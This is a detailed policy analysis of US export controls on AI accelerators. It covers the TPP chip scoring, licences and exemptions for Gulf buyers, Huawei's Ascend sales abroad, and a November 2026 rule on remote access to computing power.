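The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the bit length of those operations. Halving the bit length typically doubles the speed, so BIS can use the score to compare chips with different number formats. If a chip's formats give different scores, the highest one counts. An H100 does 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Huawei's Ascend 950DT does about 1,000 trillion and scores about 8,000. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set the main threshold at 4,800, well below both scores. An earlier test also considered how fast a chip could exchange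 data with other chips, and Nvidia got round it by slowing the links on its A800 and H800.

The formula takes no account of who designed the chip.

| Chip | Trillions of operations a second | Bits | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualcomm Cloud AI 100 Ultra, each of its four chips | 218 | 8 | 1,700 |
| Groq's first LPU | 750 | 8 | 6,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1,000 | 8 | 8,000 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 780 | 16 | 12,500 |
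| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,800 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | 20,900 |
| Nvidia B300 | 13,500 | 4 | 54,000 |
| AMD MI355X | 10,100 | 6 | About 60,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3 | About 16,000 | 16 | About 250,000 |

AMD's MI355X, which is already running in Saudi Arabia, scores higher than Nvidia's B300 because it handles 6-bit numbers as fast as 4-bit ones. Even Groq's first LPU, made on an old 14-nanometre process, is above the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which covers sales to China, also treats AMD and Nvidia alike. It allows case-by-case review of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, and gives as examples Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which only just qualifies.

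TPP is a poor measure for some unusual designs. Cerebras advertises 125 PFLOPS at 16 bits for its wafer-sized chip, which would give a TPP of 2 million. But that speed assumes the chip skips multiplications by zero, and BIS counts only the speed without skipping. The table therefore uses about an eighth of the advertised speed, a rough estimate based on the chip's 900,000 cores. Because the whole wafer counts as one chip, it still scores as much as 16 H100s, so a licence for a given number of chips would allow far more computing power from Cerebras than from Nvidia.

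Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100 Ultra raises the opposite problem, because the card divides its work among four small chips and BIS scores each chip separately. The table uses this older product because Qualcomm has announced the memory capacity of the AI200, the chip Humain plans to buy, but not its arithmetic speed. The Ultra card has a TPP of nearly 7,000, or about 1,740 per chip. To catch small chips like these, BIS also controls any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and at least 5.92 TPP per square millimetre of die. Each of Qualcomm's chips would meet both conditions if its die were smaller than about 294 square millimetres.

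The formula also leaves out memory. Nvidia's H20 scored about 2,400, less than a sixth of the H100's score, yet it could read its memory faster, which made it good at decode. The 2026 rule on China also limits memory bandwidth, but only for DRAM. Groq's LPU uses SRAM instead, so it falls below both of the rule's limits even though it reads its memory at about 80 terabytes a second, more than ten times the bandwidth permitted for DRAM.

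These oddities do little to help Gulf buyers escape American control. The most capable alternatives on offer, from AMD and Cerebras, are far above the threshold. BIS can also change the rules when a chip exposes a gap, as it did with the A800, the H800 and the H20.

### What Washington has allowed, and on what terms

In November 2025 Washington authorised G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, according to the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. In May 2025 Reuters had reported a preliminary agreement under which the UAE could import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42. The November authorisation therefore covered about a third of the chips G42 might have expected for one year.

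At the power use per chip implied by Humain's latest Nvidia deal, 35,000 chips would draw about 110 MW. Humain's October plan for up to 84 MW of Nvidia capacity fits within that, but the 250 MW of AMD systems it hopes to open in 2027 don't. Unless Humain has since received larger, unannounced approvals, it will need further US approval.

The word "equivalent" suggests that the licences could cover chips from other designers, though the Commerce Department didn't explain how it would calculate equivalence. It would most likely use TPP, because exporters must state the total TPP of the chips in their licence applications, according to the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile. They must also attach a purchase order, and BIS generally limits the licence to the quantity ordered. A Gulf buyer can use an offer from AMD to bargain with Nvidia before anyone applies. If the buyer switches suppliers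 after that, the new supplier will probably need a new licence.

The approvals also depended on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the US government hasn't published. Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) raised the idea of making them public as part of a clear roadmap for exports to the Gulf. The requirements may resemble the conditions for H200 sales to China, under which buyers have to check their customers' identities, describe the site's physical security and prevent unauthorised people from using the chips remotely.

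G42 faced limits on its Chinese links earlier. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times in December 2023 that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it couldn't work with both sides. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 four months later. Chinese companies can't get round the controls by opening Gulf offices. In May 2026, guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever it operates. Since November 2026, Gulf data centres have also faced limits on how much computing power they can rent to such companies.

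Washington wanted investment in return. Under the agreement of May 2025, the UAE promised to build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as its own. Saudi Arabia pledged that month to invest $600 billion in the United States, and raised the figure to almost $1 trillion in November, the month Humain received its licence. The Commerce Department's statement linked the licences to the wider partnerships but didn't make them conditional on these sums.

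### The UAE's exemption

In July 2026 the United States relaxed its export controls much further for the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), a rule published in the Federal Register, lets certain organisations import any number of advanced AI chips without a licence.

| Buyer in the UAE | Treatment since July 2026 | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed | Excludes state-owned companies and contractors |
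| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed | Expires on 6 April 2027 unless BIS extends it |
| Eight American companies, including Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI | No licence needed | No expiry date |
| MGX | BIS intends to review applications favourably | Still needs a licence |
| Other companies | Licence needed | Can ask to join the list |

The exemption applies whether the chip comes from Nvidia, AMD or Cerebras, so G42 can now choose among American suppliers without asking BIS each time. But G42 and Core42 must become US companies by the April deadline or apply to stay on the list. The rule doesn't define what that involves. If it means moving the headquarters or the parent company to the US, G42 would have to come more firmly under American jurisdiction to avoid the licence requirement.

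BIS can still take companies off the list, and its rules on dangerous uses and users continue to apply. The exemption may also not cover some of Cerebras's Emirati business. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, Cerebras's largest customer in 2025, isn't named on the list, so it would need a licence to import Cerebras systems unless BIS treats it as a government agency.

Saudi Arabia and Qatar have no equivalent rule. Both are in a group of countries for which BIS requires licences, and the November 2026 rule made that requirement formal again.

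BIS attributed the UAE's treatment to military cooperation, trade and more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. It singled out the UAE's role in Operation Epic Fury, the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February 2026. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military*, also linked the change to the UAE's growing importance in American strategy towards Iran. The stated reasons don't include competition between Nvidia and other chip designers.

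Critics suspect that MGX's business ties to the Trump family also influenced the rule. MGX had invested $2 billion in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance using a digital currency from World Liberty Financial, a company affiliated with the family. After BIS promised to favour MGX's applications, Senator Elizabeth Warren called on the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to testify about the rule and its security risks, as *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports. The timing doesn't prove that the investment influenced the decision. But if personal or political ties helped the UAE, another administration could reverse the rule more easily than if it rested on a settled judgement about security.

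### The review of G42's stake in Cerebras

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) reviews foreign investments in American chip designers, separately from the export licences that cover the chips Gulf companies buy. It can impose conditions on an investment or recommend that the president block it. CFIUS examined G42's 2024 agreement to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares, partly because of G42's past links to China.

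Cerebras and G42 changed the deal so that G42 would receive only non-voting shares, and argued that the purchase no longer needed the committee's approval. Cerebras announced at the end of March 2025 that the committee had cleared the investment.

The committee didn't stop G42 from investing in Cerebras. Because of the concession on votes, however, G42 can share in the company's profits but can't use its stake to direct chips to Abu Dhabi. A larger stake with voting rights would make G42's supply more secure, but it would also give the committee more reason to object.

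### Huawei's offers abroad

Huawei has been looking for Gulf customers since at least July 2025, when Bloomberg reported that it had offered small quantities of its Ascend 910B chips, in the low thousands, to buyers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand. Huawei had also offered remote access to its newer CloudMatrix 384 systems in China. Bloomberg identified no completed sale, and no large Ascend installation in the Gulf has been reported since.

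Malaysia has come closer to buying Huawei's chips. In May 2025 a deputy minister announced that the country would deploy 3,000 Ascend chips by 2026, but the minister's office withdrew the statement a day later. In September 2026 the government was seriously evaluating Huawei's hardware for a 2 billion ringgit ($494 million) project to give Malaysia more control over its national data, according to Bloomberg's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). The chip under consideration was the Ascend 910C, but the number of chips was unclear and Malaysia hadn't announced a supplier (Wang, *Malaysia weighs Huawei Ascend 910C for MYR2 billion sovereign AI cloud*, 2026).

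At Huawei's September price in China of about $16,000 per 910C, the whole budget would buy about 30,000 chips, but it also has to cover servers, buildings and software. Huawei could probably supply even 30,000, which is only 7% of the 910Cs it may make in 2026. Malaysia is still deciding, so Telecompaper was premature in describing the project as the first known case of a foreign government choosing Chinese accelerators over American ones. But American chips have since become harder for Malaysia to buy, because the November rule added it to the countries that need licences, as Morrison Foerster explain.

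Huawei's bid in Egypt was smaller but drew a clearer American response. *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that Huawei offered 2,008 Ascend chips and that the State Department was assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. Six to ten of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, worth roughly $20 million to $30 million, could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic, depending on the Ascend model. American officials were evidently willing to put effort into stopping even a small Huawei sale.

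Mark Chen, who runs Huawei's cloud business in Latin America, said the company was also considering deploying Ascend chips there (Patrick (2026), in *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). The Straits Times described Huawei as leading a Beijing-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology.

Three weeks later Huawei's Xu Zhijun was more cautious. According to Huxiu, he said that Huawei had no plan for now to expand fully into foreign markets because of the shortage at home, and he urged suppliers to produce more, faster. That makes a sale on the scale of the Gulf's plans unlikely, though Huawei could still make smaller sales such as the one in Egypt, which would take about one in every 750 chips it may make this year.

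To match the 8-bit computing power of the 35,000 GB300s that Humain may buy under its licence, Huawei would need to supply about 157,000 Ascend 950DTs. That is half of the 950DTs in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026. Matching G42's 2025 licence as well would take nearly all of them. Matching only the memory bandwidth would take 70,000 950DTs for each licence, which is still more than Huawei is likely to spare while Chinese companies are waiting for chips.

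### The American warning about Ascend

Even a buyer that finds enough Ascends would risk US penalties. In May 2025, BIS published guidance warning that anyone who used Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D could be breaking US law, wherever they were. BIS initially announced that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated US export controls, then softened this to a warning of the risk.

An Ascend chip above the TPP threshold probably depends on American design software or manufacturing equipment, so under the foreign direct product rule it needed a US licence that Huawei didn't have. General Prohibition 10 forbids people to buy, use, finance, transport or service a product if they know that someone broke the rules in supplying it. BIS has said publicly that it presumes a violation, so a buyer would find it hard to claim ignorance. BIS made an exception for people who obtain the chips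 only to test or analyse them.

The guidance came out before the Ascend 950, but its reasoning would apply to that chip, because SMIC's factories also contain American equipment. A chip made in a factory free of American technology would fall outside the rule, but China doesn't yet have such a factory for advanced chips.

Washington can't easily send inspectors into a data centre in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur to look for Huawei's Ascend chips, but it can threaten the owner's access to American products. That threat is stronger against Humain or G42 than against a Malaysian government project with one cluster, because the Gulf companies have tens of thousands of American chips on order. *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning* (Stan, 2026) presents the Malaysian plan as defying the guidance. If Malaysia installs the chips and keeps its access to Nvidia's, other governments will take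 the warning less seriously. China's commerce ministry, meanwhile, said in May 2025 that anyone who helped enforce the guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

### China's own export controls

A Gulf state that turned to Huawei would also need Beijing's consent. On 16 October 2026 the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft also covers deploying restricted models abroad. It exempts technology that is already public, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect.

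The draft controls technology rather than banning the sale of chips. But a supernode is useful only with its network, its management software and often the help of Huawei's engineers, and some of that may count as controlled cluster technology. If so, Beijing could approve the hardware and still withhold what a customer needs to run thousands of chips together. The rules could help China limit what it shares, or give it something to bargain with, as American licences do for Washington. A Gulf buyer would then need China's permission instead of America's, or both if it kept any American chips.

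### Does a choice of suppliers give the Gulf bargaining power?

The argument that Huawei gives the Gulf states leverage over Washington rests on American fears of the company. The Commerce Department presented the 2025 licences as a way to promote American dominance in AI, and refusing them would have left an opening for a Chinese competitor. The American response in Egypt shows that Huawei doesn't have to win a contract to affect American behaviour. On this view, a Gulf government can get better terms from Washington by listening to Huawei's offer, even if it never buys a chip.

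But a threat to leave is less effective when the other supplier can't deliver. Egypt could meet a large part of its needs with 2,008 Ascends, while Humain would need more than 150,000 to replace one licence. Humain also couldn't switch gradually, because buying even a few thousand Ascends might put all its American supplies at risk, so Huawei would have to replace nearly everything at once. And many of the Gulf's customers are American companies, such as OpenAI, which would have little use for a data centre of Ascends.

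Being able to choose among American chip designers gives the Gulf states ordinary commercial bargaining power. Humain can ask AMD to beat Nvidia's price, or offer to become Qualcomm's first large customer for AI chips, though no public contract shows how much Humain has saved this way.

The evidence therefore suggests that the choice of suppliers affects prices and delivery times but leaves Washington's veto in place. The Gulf states can influence how Washington uses that veto, mainly through their money, energy and military value. The Middle East Institute argues that the United States has to build more computing capacity overseas to stay ahead of China, and that the Gulf has become the main place to do it. The July exemption supports this explanation, since the UAE won it while relying more heavily than ever on American chips.

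A surplus of Chinese chips would do the most to weaken American control over the Gulf's chip supply. Early signs would include falling Ascend prices, shorter waits for Chinese customers and a Huawei sale of tens of thousands of chips abroad. On Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, which counts only chips with Chinese HBM, replacing the chips covered by both 2025 Gulf licences would take about 16% of Huawei's computing power for the year. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, it would take about 1%. The Gulf's needs will also have grown by then, but a threat to buy from Huawei would be much more believable.

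Washington could also push Gulf buyers towards Chinese chips by refusing licences too often. If it refused Humain licences for a year or two, Humain would have to choose between weaker Chinese chips and no new chips at all, and it would have less American supply left to lose. Chips already in the Gulf would keep working after a refusal, so every large delivery gives a buyer a few more years to look for another supplier. The UAE's position will become clearer on 6 April 2027, the date by which G42 must become an American company, secure a new approval or go back to applying for licences.

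## What does a separate Chinese chip supply mean for export controls?

American controls on finished chips still keep a lot of computing power from China, because Huawei can supply so little itself. If Chinese output grows as planned, those controls will matter less, and China's progress will depend more on controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), chipmaking tools and foundries.

### Sell, deny or control the tools

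Jensen Huang has made the best-known case for selling chips to China. He argues that Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips help improve Huawei's software instead of CUDA, and that Huawei gains revenue, experience and eventually a product it can sell to the rest of the world. In May 2025 he called the controls a failure that had pushed Chinese companies to develop faster. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told CNBC that July that the United States should sell China enough for its developers to get "addicted" to American technology. David Sacks, who was then advising President Trump on AI, made a similar argument. Continued sales also let Washington threaten to cut China off later.

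This case assumes that Beijing would let its companies stay dependent on Nvidia. Its restrictions on the H200 suggest otherwise, and Sacks himself said in December 2025 that China was rejecting the chips because it wanted independence in semiconductors. The case also assumes that Nvidia would take customers from Huawei. Huawei currently can't meet demand at home, so it would probably sell every chip it makes even if more H200s arrived, though competition would lower its prices. Chinese suppliers were expected to sell about $21 billion of AI chips in 2026, so a 20% price cut would cost them about $4 billion a year, which the third phase of the Big Fund alone could cover for a decade.

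The argument for selling Nvidia chips to China is stronger when it comes to software. A laboratory with plenty of Nvidia chips has little reason to write kernels for Huawei's Ascend chips, so H200 sales could slow the improvement of CANN, Huawei's software for Ascend, even while Huawei sells every chip it makes. But whoever buys those chips will still have to get their software working on them, so some of that improvement would continue.

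Supporters of denial, including the Council on Foreign Relations, think the United States should use its lead while Chinese output is small. The founder of MiniMax has said that limited computing power is the main constraint on the company's newest model, which suggests the controls hurt. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI developer Anthropic, has also argued for strict controls. Like Huang, he has a commercial interest, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. Denial can succeed without stopping China's chip industry, as long as the withheld chips would have helped Chinese AI more than the controls help Huawei.

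The case for denying China chips therefore depends heavily on how soon the most important advances in AI arrive. If they come within two or three years, Chinese developers will have to rely mainly on the chips they can get now, which favours denial. If they come in the 2030s, a stronger Huawei could matter more than the chips China went without in 2026.

Others would put the strictest controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory. A tool can help make new chips for a decade or more, whereas a chip supplies computing power for several years. In October 2025 the US House committee on competition with China reported that the five largest toolmakers had legally sold about $38 billion of equipment to Chinese customers in 2024, and it called for much broader restrictions.

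Suppose one of ASML's NXT:1980 lithography machines exposes 275 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to expose each wafer 35 times. It could process about 4,600 wafers a month, and Huawei needs only about 3,500 a month to make more than a million Ascend 950s a year. The factory would also need many other machines and enough memory, but the example shows why some people worry more about exports of chipmaking tools than about exports of chips.

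This position is compatible with either selling chips to China or denying them. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for new controls on the components of chipmaking tools, and five months later Trump agreed to allow sales of the H200 to China. American policy in 2024 came close to the combination that helps Huawei most, which is denying China chips while selling it tools. Huawei then gets both the customers and the means to supply them.

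### Did the controls create China's chip industry?

China was building its chip industry long before October 2022, when BIS restricted sales of AI chips and the tools to make them. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, called those controls "a genuine landmark in U.S.-China relations".

| | Before October 2022 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Big Fund | 343 billion yuan in two phases | 344 billion yuan in a third phase |
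| Chip design | Cambricon founded in 2016, first Ascends announced in 2018 | A new Ascend generation planned every year, four stock listings by smaller designers |
| Huawei's purchases of chipmaking equipment | Almost none, even in 2022 | About $7.3 billion in 2024 |
| Nvidia's share of the Chinese market | About 95%, according to Huang | About 8%, as forecast for 2026 |
| Pressure on buyers | Few requirements for private companies | Import approvals, cheaper electricity for domestic chips, rules for state-funded data centres |

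State investment continued roughly on its old schedule after the controls. The Big Fund raised new money in 2014, 2019 and 2024. Its second phase was 47% larger than its first, and its third was 69% larger than its second. Growth sped up, but by less than one would expect if the controls had created the programme. Customers' behaviour changed much more. Many Chinese internet companies that had little reason to try an Ascend chip before the controls now have no better choice.

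The comparison has two weaknesses. First, China already faced some American controls before October 2022. BIS had restricted Huawei in May 2019, five months before the Big Fund's second phase, so only the first phase shows what Beijing would spend without that pressure. Second, OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the controls began. Spending on AI chips then rose sharply around the world, and Chinese designers would have gained from that even if Nvidia had been free to sell in China.

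By late 2025, Beijing was refusing American chips that were legal to buy, which shows that it wanted domestic substitutes. This is good evidence that selling H200s wouldn't restore Nvidia's old position. It is weaker evidence of why Beijing adopted the policy, because by then officials had seen three years of American controls and had reason to expect more.

Without controls on accelerators, the Chinese state would probably still have bought domestic ones, while private companies would have switched much more slowly. Ordinary computer processors offer a rough comparison, because the United States has not restricted most sales of them to China. Beijing still told government agencies to phase out Intel's and AMD's processors, the Financial Times reported in March 2024. Intel earned 29% of its revenue in China that year, although some of that came from processors that went into computers Chinese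 factories exported.

The controls on chips probably sped up China's switch to domestic AI chips, though they didn't create the industry that makes them. The controls on chipmaking tools and high-bandwidth memory limited how many chips that industry could make. Nobody can measure either effect well, because nobody knows how many Ascend chips Huawei would have sold, or how good SMIC's process would be, if BIS had done nothing in 2022.

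### What a batch of H200s would add

A comparison with Huawei's output gives a sense of how much is at stake in each sale. It uses these assumptions:

- An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and has 4.8 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth.
- Huawei makes the 1.5 million chips in Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, worth 880,000 H100-equivalents.
- Huawei sells all of them whether or not the H200s arrive.

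| H200s | Where the number comes from | Compared with Huawei's arithmetic in 2026 | Compared with Huawei's memory bandwidth in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | The most Beijing was reportedly ready to approve in July | 23% | 25% |
| 600,000 | Chips waiting in Hong Kong in early November | 68% | 75% |
| 1 million | The American allowance for ten companies | 114% | 124% |

For training, the H200s would add even more. Half of Huawei's chips are 950PRs, which it designed mainly for reading requests. Excluding those, Huawei's 2026 output is about 500,000 H100-equivalents, and the Hong Kong stockpile alone would provide a fifth more than that. Nvidia's better software would widen the gap. The stockpile would amount to less than 3% of the computing power that Nvidia is expected to ship in 2026.

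American rules also limit such sales. The January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows an exporter to send China at most half as much of a product as it has shipped to customers in the United States. Nvidia would therefore need to have shipped 1.2 million H200s to American customers before it could send 600,000 to China. An independent laboratory must also test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

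The third assumption matters most. China would gain less if H200 sales displaced some of Huawei's, but Huawei would have to cut production by 68% in 2026 to offset 600,000 H200s, and no one expects that while its Ascend chips are scarce.

Huang's argument looks better over a longer period. In Epoch AI's optimistic case, Huawei makes at least 12 million H100-equivalents in 2030. If selling 600,000 H200s now made Huawei's output 5% lower that year, the lost output would offset the sale, though China would have had the H200s for four years by then. There is little evidence on whether the effect would be 5% or close to zero. Memory and tools limit Huawei's production more than lack of customers does, which suggests the effect would be small.

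### Which controls keep their value

Controls on finished chips lose value fastest as China's output grows. In Epoch AI's forecast, Huawei makes only about a million H100-equivalents with Chinese HBM in 2028, so 600,000 H200s would equal 60% of that year's output. In Epoch's optimistic case for 2030, the same number of H200s would equal 3% to 5%. Controls on Nvidia's newest chips will stay useful longer than controls on the H200, because Huawei isn't expected to match those chips this decade.

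HBM is the most valuable component to control now, and controls on it work best when they take effect immediately. Samsung shipped 7 million stacks to China in the weeks before the HBM controls took full effect. At eight stacks per chip, and with a fifth lost in packaging, those stacks could supply 700,000 Ascend 910Cs, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents. A few weeks' notice gave China enough memory for well over half of Huawei's estimated computing power in 2026.

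China still gets less computing power from HBM obtained separately for its own chips than from the same amount inside an Nvidia chip. The 288 gigabytes in a B300 would supply three Ascend 950DTs with 96 gigabytes each, which together equal about 1.5 H100s. The B300 equals about 3.4 H100s by the measure in the export rules. As CXMT produces more HBM, each smuggled stack will make less difference to China's total, and the HBM control will become less useful.

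Controls on foundry services will probably become more valuable for a few years. In Epoch AI's forecast for 2028, weaker logic holds back Huawei's total computing power nearly as much as its smaller memory supply does. Much of Nvidia's advantage in logic comes from TSMC's denser circuits and larger packages, so a Chinese designer with plenty of domestic HBM would gain a lot from access to TSMC. The 2.9 million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC show how much a lapse in controls can help it. Used in pairs, they could make 1.45 million 910Cs, equivalent to more than Huawei's estimated output for 2026.

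Controls on chipmaking tools take years to have their full effect, because China can keep using the machines it already has. They matter more as China tries to expand chip production, and will matter much less once Chinese toolmakers can supply good replacements. For the most advanced lithography, that is unlikely before 2030. Machines already in China still need spare parts and maintenance, so governments can reduce their output by restricting both. The objection about substitution also applies to tool controls, since refused sales push Chinese chipmakers to buy from Chinese toolmakers.

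Renting computing power differs from buying chips because the chips never enter China. *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls* (Garcia Herrero, 2026) reports that Chinese companies dominate the rental market in Southeast Asia's data centres, where they can use the latest American chips. Controls on rental will matter as long as those chips are better or more plentiful than Chinese ones. Renting is the safest form of selling for the United States, because a government can end a rental at any time but can't recall a chip that has been sold. But a company that has trained a model abroad can copy the weights to China and keep them.

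### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, renting out computing power mostly fell outside American export controls. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power through the cloud wasn't an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. Ordinary commercial rental remained legal, but in 2025 BIS warned that access for training AI models could need a licence if it might help China's military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*.

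The new rule avoids this problem by controlling the chips according to who will use them. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The rule also covers computing power provided to these companies' foreign subsidiaries, if the ultimate parent is in one of those countries. BIS will review applications case by case.

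The limit is a combined TPP of 12 million, which equals about 760 H100s or 220 B300s (roughly three of Nvidia's 72-chip racks). At the power use given earlier, 220 B300s would draw about 0.7 megawatts, which supports Garcia Herrero's view that the limit covers almost any AI data centre. The H800s DeepSeek used to train V3 have 2.7 times the computing power the limit allows.

According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds together data centres that share resources, balance work between them and copy data so that they operate as one. A Chinese company might still rent a little computing power from each of ten unconnected operators. This would work for running finished models, because separate sites can serve separate users, but it would work badly for training a large model, which needs thousands of chips with fast connections between them.

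The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after it receives the chips. Data centres that already served such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", a threat that matters mainly to operators that want more American chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier rentals could be challenged.

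Systems that recommend products or social media posts are exempt. The exemption protects a large and mostly harmless business, but the same chips can train language models. BIS will have to rely on data centre operators to notice if a customer changes what it runs.

Another provision requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of who will use them. BIS chose these countries because it sees a high risk that chips will be diverted from them, and the commerce secretary can add others. American companies are exempt if suppliers file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian company can. When deciding on licences for other buyers, BIS will consider each country's export controls and how well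 it cooperates, Huxiu reports. Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter controls.

The foundry provisions tighten a rule from January 2025, Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. A foundry that makes logic chips on a 16- or 14-nanometre process or better must presume that they are controlled AI chips. ET News's *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다* (2026) describes three ways to overcome this presumption:

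- The US government has approved or authorised the designer.
- The foundry verifies the chip itself.
- An approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer transistors than a limit, normally 30 billion. For comparison, an H100 has 80 billion.

The new rule leaves only the first option for designers that are based in, or have their ultimate parent in, China, the five newly restricted countries or other countries where AI chips need a licence. The aim is to stop a Chinese company from setting up a shell company in Southeast Asia and splitting an AI chip into parts small enough to pass. Part of the burden falls on small designers of ordinary chips, which had used the other two options because they lacked American approval. The rule also affects Samsung and five other South Korean companies on the list of 24 approved packagers.

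The rule also formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and BIS never enforced. BIS keeps the worldwide reach of its foreign direct product rule for advanced chips but drops the AI Diffusion Rule's controls on model weights.

The Treasury and the National Security Council helped BIS write the November rule, according to *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026). The government issued the rule without first asking for public comment (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). Companies can comment until 19 January 2027, so BIS may still change the threshold or the test for connected data centres.

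### Objections to the rule

Critics warn that the rule could push buyers towards Chinese chips. *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies* (Okun and Viterale, 2026) says that companies in Singapore and Malaysia are finding it harder to belong to both the American and the Chinese technology systems. A Malaysian operator with mostly Chinese customers may see little reason to stay with Nvidia if it needs a licence for every expansion.

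The main counterargument is that Huawei has too few chips to replace Nvidia's in large data centres, as is also the case in the Gulf. It could still supply a small data centre, since about 1,000 Ascend 950DTs would match the 8-bit speed of the 220 B300s allowed under the limit. The rule could therefore help Huawei win its first foreign customers, even if its chips replaced little of the region's American hardware.

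A more immediate effect may be to push Chinese companies onto domestic chips. Those that trained models in Malaysia will have to apply for licences, use less computing power or move work to Huawei's Ascend chips. Moving to Ascend would give Huawei the demanding customers Huang warned about. Defenders of the rule can answer that Huawei already has more customers than it can supply, so companies that lose access abroad will mostly train less for now. This argument will weaken as Huawei makes more chips.

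The cost to Southeast Asia could be large. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35% of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026, or 123.5 billion ringgit, according to *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026). A former manager of a data centre project told Mustaffa that up to half of the future capacity under contract in the region "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and some of that capacity might not have been built anyway, since he also said that operators sometimes reserve electricity they may never use. But *SE Asian Data Center Boom to Likely Cool as Nvidia Tightens Supply* (Yicai Global, 2026) reports that Nvidia has told partners in the region it is temporarily suspending shipments, so some projects face delays before BIS has ruled on their applications.

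Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expects the rule to reduce demand for AI computing across Southeast Asia, most of all in Malaysia, according to inews24's *美, 동남아 데이터센터 정조준* (2026). Data centres with American owners or few Chinese customers should be less affected. The exemption for recommendation systems protects some Chinese business in the region, since online shops and social media companies rely heavily on these systems.

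Governments in the region have mostly chosen to cooperate. Ang (2026) reports in *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* that Singapore called itself "a trusted international business hub" and said it was discussing the details with Washington. Indonesia promised to enforce the rule. Huxiu reports that Malaysia is considering a law requiring data centres to disclose who operates them and which AI chips they import. Such a law could help Malaysian companies get licences and would give the government much more information about the chips in the country.

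Enforcement may be the hardest problem. The United States and Singapore are investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, over the suspected diversion of chips to China. BIS began investigating the company in 2024, and on 24 November the United States put Megaspeed and six related entities on its trade blacklist. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have delayed restrictions on the company to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). If so, diplomatic concerns may weaken the new rule as much as any gap in its wording.

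### Bills in Congress

The November rule applies to chips that companies export or transfer abroad, so it doesn't appear to cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a data centre inside the United States. Congress could close this gap with the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS directly regulate foreign persons' remote access to controlled products. The House of Representatives passed the bill on 12 January 2026, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. An earlier version passed the House in 2024 but stalled in the Senate.

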